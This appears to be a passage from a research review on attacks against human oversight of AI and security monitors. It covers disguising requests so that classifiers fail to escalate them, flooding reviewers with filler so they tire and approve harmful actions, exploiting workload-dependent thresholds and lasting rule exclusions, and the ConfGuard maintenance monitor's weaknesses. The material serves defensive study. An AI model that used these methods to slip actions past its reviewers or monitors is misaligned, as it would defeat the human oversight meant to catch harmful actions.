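The success rates include only attacks that the model escalated in their original form. No person could examine ten requests a second. If an analyst clears 12 alerts an hour, 240 ordinary requests an hour would produce enough false alarms to occupy them fully at a false alarm rate of 5%, while at 0.1% it would take 12,000.

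The 43% for Jev overstates how reliable the disguises were, because Jev's scores for the same request vary. Across five repeat tests of each disguised request, Jev escalated 60% of the time, and only 4 of the 43 requests passed all five. Clef's scores did not vary, so every request that had passed once passed again.

An adversary who can query the model can also use it to select filler. Kisielewicz and colleagues collected 503 harmless requests that looked like attacks, and Jev escalated 51 of them. An adversary who sent only requests like those 51 might need little more than ten requests a second, instead of 200, to fill the second stage. Clef also escalated about half of the 51, so filler selected on one model can work against another. A website can't easily block such requests, because real customers send them too.

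A single edit can help attacks avoid review and also flood reviewers with harmless requests. The researchers added about 3,000 meaningless characters to requests and tested them on ModernBERT, a language model they had trained to recognise known attacks. The share of attacks it escalated fell from 93% to 43%, while the share of harmless requests it escalated rose from 5% to 50%. Clef escalated nearly every padded request, harmful or not, so against Clef the padding was useful only for flooding reviewers. A rule against such long requests would also have refused 7% of the legitimate requests in the researchers' recordings.

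### How many cases a tiring reviewer should see

Turan simulated both sides of the conflict for a person who approves an AI agent's actions. Write load for the number of actions the reviewer has received so far and C for the number they can judge before they begin to tire. The chance that they judge a dangerous action correctly is:

**r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))**

If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions. The reviewer's catch rate for dangerous actions then falls to 50% by the 50th action and is 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this formula to the 125 difficult actions described in the first section and tried different thresholds.

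| Capacity (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the software escalates every action, dangerous actions get through only if the tired reviewer approves them. Escalating fewer actions lets some dangerous ones through without review, but the reviewer is less tired and catches a larger share of the rest, so fewer get through overall.

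Even the safest policy overloads this reviewer, because escalating 64% of 125 actions produces 80 reviews, more than three times the reviewer's capacity of 25. The software separated safe actions from dangerous ones too poorly for a higher threshold to be worthwhile. The actions were also unusually dangerous, with 83 of the 125 needing approval or blocking, so the percentages are a poor guide to an ordinary working day.

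Turan then simulated a flood in which one harmful action follows a series of harmless fillers. The software gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the reviewer had a capacity of 25 actions. With a threshold of 10, the software escalated 88% of routine actions, so after 50 fillers the reviewer had received 44, and the harmful action had a 40% chance of approval. With a threshold of 35, the software escalated only 26%, and the harmful action had no chance of approval until the adversary had sent about 100 fillers. Its chance reached the model's maximum of 80% by about 250 fillers.

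The higher threshold helps only if the adversary sends ordinary actions. An adversary who knew which harmless actions score above 35 could tire the reviewer with little more than 25 of them, whichever threshold is used.

The simulation also assumes that the software escalates the harmful action at both thresholds. In practice, the higher one would let more harmful actions pass without review, and it would give an adversary more room for evasion. To see how much this could matter, suppose the software escalates 95% of harmful actions at the lower threshold and 70% at the higher one. (These percentages are illustrative.) Turan's formula then gives these chances that a harmful action gets through:

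| Fillers sent | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 30% |
| 30 | 10% | 30% |
| 50 | 43% | 30% |
| 100 | 81% | 33% |
| 250 | 81% | 86% |

The higher threshold is better only for floods of intermediate size. With few fillers, the reviewer can cope with the extra escalations, so the lower threshold is much safer. With very many fillers, the reviewer is exhausted at either threshold, and the higher one only adds to the actions that nobody reviews.

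All of this depends on an assumed fatigue curve, as FALCON does. No people took part, and the simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue. One author labelled all 125 actions, and the majority view of three simulated reviewers matched those labels only 74% of the time. Turan presents the general pattern, that more escalation eventually reduces safety, as a reason to study real reviewers.

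### Thresholds that rise with the workload

Some organisations have let staffing determine the threshold. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that U.S. Bank limited its money-laundering alerts according to its staffing and resources, and the bank's parent company accepted this. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018), the bank had set its software since 2004 to produce a fixed number of certain alerts each month, instead of using a threshold based on risk. When the bank tested transactions below the cut-off, it concluded that it was missing many potentially suspicious ones.

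FinCEN (2018) found that the bank had devoted too few resources to its anti-money-laundering programme from 2011 to 2014. The penalty included a $70 million payment to the Treasury. The case shows that a threshold tied to capacity can let through a lot of suspicious activity even without an attack.

If a system sends reviewers only its highest-scoring cases, up to a fixed number, the threshold for review rises whenever more cases score high. It also rises if the software is designed to raise it when reviewers are busy. An adversary could therefore send filler to raise the threshold, then submit a harmful case that scores just below it. This is an inference from how such rules work, and there seems to be no public record of anyone doing it.

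Suppose a flood raises the threshold in the example with three warning signs from 0.4 to 0.55. The minimum cost of disguising a case falls from 4 to 1, so a case worth 3 goes from unprofitable to a profit of 2. On each case worth more than 4, the adversary saves 3. If the flood costs 60, the adversary needs more than 20 such cases to come out ahead, so this method would suit someone with many harmful cases to submit at once, such as a thief with a large batch of stolen cards.

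*Queue & AI* warns that adversaries who learn which cases get little review can concentrate their attacks just below any fixed review threshold. Changing the threshold unpredictably would make it harder to learn, but an adversary who controls part of the workload can predict a threshold that changes with it.

An organisation can respond to overload without changing the threshold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when escalations exceed it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. A flood can still delay legitimate work under this approach, but it doesn't make evasion easier.

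### Exclusions that outlast the noise

Security staff can also reduce false alarms by adding exclusions, the permanent exceptions to detection rules described earlier. For example, one Sigma rule raises an alert when someone deletes certain important Windows tasks. Upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus software also delete some of these tasks, so in 2022 a maintainer excluded accounts whose names end in a dollar sign, which belong to machines. The change was reasonable, but the rule now ignores an intruder who acts through such an account.

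*The Exclusion Ratchet* traced these changes through nine years of the public Sigma collection. Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up with more exclusions than they started with.

A program produced these counts by comparing successive versions of each rule. In a hand-checked sample of the additions it found, 48 of the 58 clear cases were genuine, so the true number of additions may be closer to 1,360. The ratio is more reliable than either count because the program can make mistakes in both directions.

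How useful an exclusion is to an intruder depends on what it names. Many name a program's file or folder, and if a rule ignores every program with a certain file name, an intruder can give malware that name. A process with no special privileges could exploit 64.1% of the 5,336 file names and paths in the exclusions. Exploiting another 33.0% required permission to write to a protected folder. The paper recommends starting any review with the 12.3% that unprivileged processes can exploit and that are also broad, such as those that cover a whole folder.

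Exclusions probably last because they remove the evidence that would lead someone to reconsider them. Staff usually review a rule after it raises an alert, and an excluded event raises none. Few exclusions were withdrawn, and 76% of those withdrawals happened in the first year. Exclusions lasted about as long when no other rule covered the attack technique as when another did, so maintainers do not seem to have reviewed the riskiest exclusions first.

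One rule flags programs that load a Windows component for handling backup copies, as ransomware does just before it encrypts files. The rule ignores everything in the "Program Files" folders. According to a note, each organisation should replace this exclusion with exclusions for the specific programs it uses. Despite this note, the exclusion in the public version has not changed for three and a half years.

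False alarms evidently led to many of these exclusions. When the paper could match an addition to a single maintainer note, the note mentioned false alarms or something similar 30.9% of the time, compared with 3.0% for unrelated revisions. But the study does not show that adversaries caused any of these false alarms, and it observed neither attackers nor working security centres.

To create an exclusion in the public collection, an adversary would have to influence maintainers who hear from many organisations. It would probably be easier to cause false alarms at one organisation until its own staff added an exclusion, though the study could not observe exclusions added this way. The adversary could also use an exclusion that is already public, without causing any false alarms.

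This route from flooding to evasion is slower than raising a threshold, but its effects can last much longer because an exclusion stays until someone removes it. A threshold that rises with the workload should fall again when the filler stops.

### A maintenance monitor tested against both attacks

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tests a system that protects an AI agent for scheduling maintenance. The tests include attempts to avoid escalation and attempts to cause it. A model uses sensor readings to estimate how many cycles of use a machine has left, and the agent decides whether the machine needs work. An adversary who can alter the readings could make a failing machine look healthy, which the researchers call suppression.

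ConfGuard compares each estimate with the machine's recent history. A machine's remaining life cannot rise, and it falls by no more than one cycle for each cycle of use. If recent estimates imply that 20 cycles remain and the next estimate is 80, at least one of those estimates is wrong. The risk score depends mainly on how far the new estimate is outside the possible range, measured in cycles. If the score exceeds a threshold, ConfGuard sends the decision to a human maintenance planner.

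The main test used data from 100 simulated jet engines and an adversary who knew the threshold. Under a simpler monitor, which only checked whether estimates fell within a fixed range, the adversary could achieve suppression at 15.1% of the points tested on failing engines. ConfGuard reduced this to zero, and only 2.7% of unaltered readings led to escalation. On other data, ConfGuard reduced suppression without eliminating it, from 80.8% to 9.9% for engines with more varied operating conditions and from 50.0% to 18.3% for an air compressor on the Porto metro.

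The zero applies to an adversary who makes a single attempt against an accurate history. An adversary who kept altering the readings achieved suppression 22.1% of the time with or without a monitor, because the limit was how far altered readings could raise the model's estimates. The same adversary could also make healthy engines seem to need urgent maintenance 63.8% of the time despite ConfGuard, because each accepted estimate became part of the history used to judge the next.

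The same design makes escalation easy to cause. An adversary who altered readings to look physically impossible caused 96.1% of queries to be escalated. Arunkumar and colleagues assume that a planner spends half an hour on each escalation. At that rate, escalations from an agent that makes 100 decisions a day would take up 48 hours of planners' time a day, instead of less than an hour and a half.

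Lowering the threshold would have given the planners more work without stopping a patient adversary. In a version of ConfGuard that used a shorter history, lowering the threshold from 18.2 cycles to 10.8 raised the share of unaltered readings that led to escalation from 3.0% to 16.5%. The adversary's success rate at making healthy engines appear to need urgent maintenance fell only from 86.8% to 77.5%.

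Arunkumar and colleagues suggest defending against forced escalation by limiting how many escalations each machine can cause and watching for an unusual rate across all machines, but they tested neither idea. They also did not test how well planners judge cases when nearly everything reaches them. They point out that operators tend to switch off monitors that raise too many false alarms. If that happened here, the adversary could stop the flood and use suppression against the unprotected agent.

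### What the organisation can see

A rise in escalations from 3% to 96% is hard to miss, whereas evasion gives the operator no comparable sign of an attack. Arunkumar and colleagues describe forced escalation as "loud" and count this as a limit on the damage, because the operator at least learns that an attack is under way.

A flood can also hide the evasion. Under both attacks, the reviewer stops an average of 1.2 harmful cases a day, compared with 2.7 under a flood alone. The difference is too small to notice in a single day, so a manager would probably blame the whole fall from 8.1 on the flood. If the evasion continued after the flood ended, the reviewer would still stop only 3.6 a day, and the manager might conclude that the staff had not yet recovered.

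Planted test cases can help separate the two explanations if they bypass risk scoring and go directly into the queue. If reviewers catch 90% of the planted cases but find fewer than half as many real ones as before, fatigue is an unlikely cause. Either adversaries are submitting fewer harmful cases or more of those cases are scoring below the threshold, and only checking cases below the threshold can show which.

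Evasion is easier to notice while the adversary is still searching for a disguise, if they search on the live system. Kisielewicz and colleagues used up to 300 queries per attack, and most failed attempts on a live system would reach the second stage. Someone who tried to disguise 100 attacks this way could cause thousands of escalations, which would itself be a flood. An adversary who practises on a public model or a private copy causes no escalations while searching, so the organisation sees at most the finished disguise.
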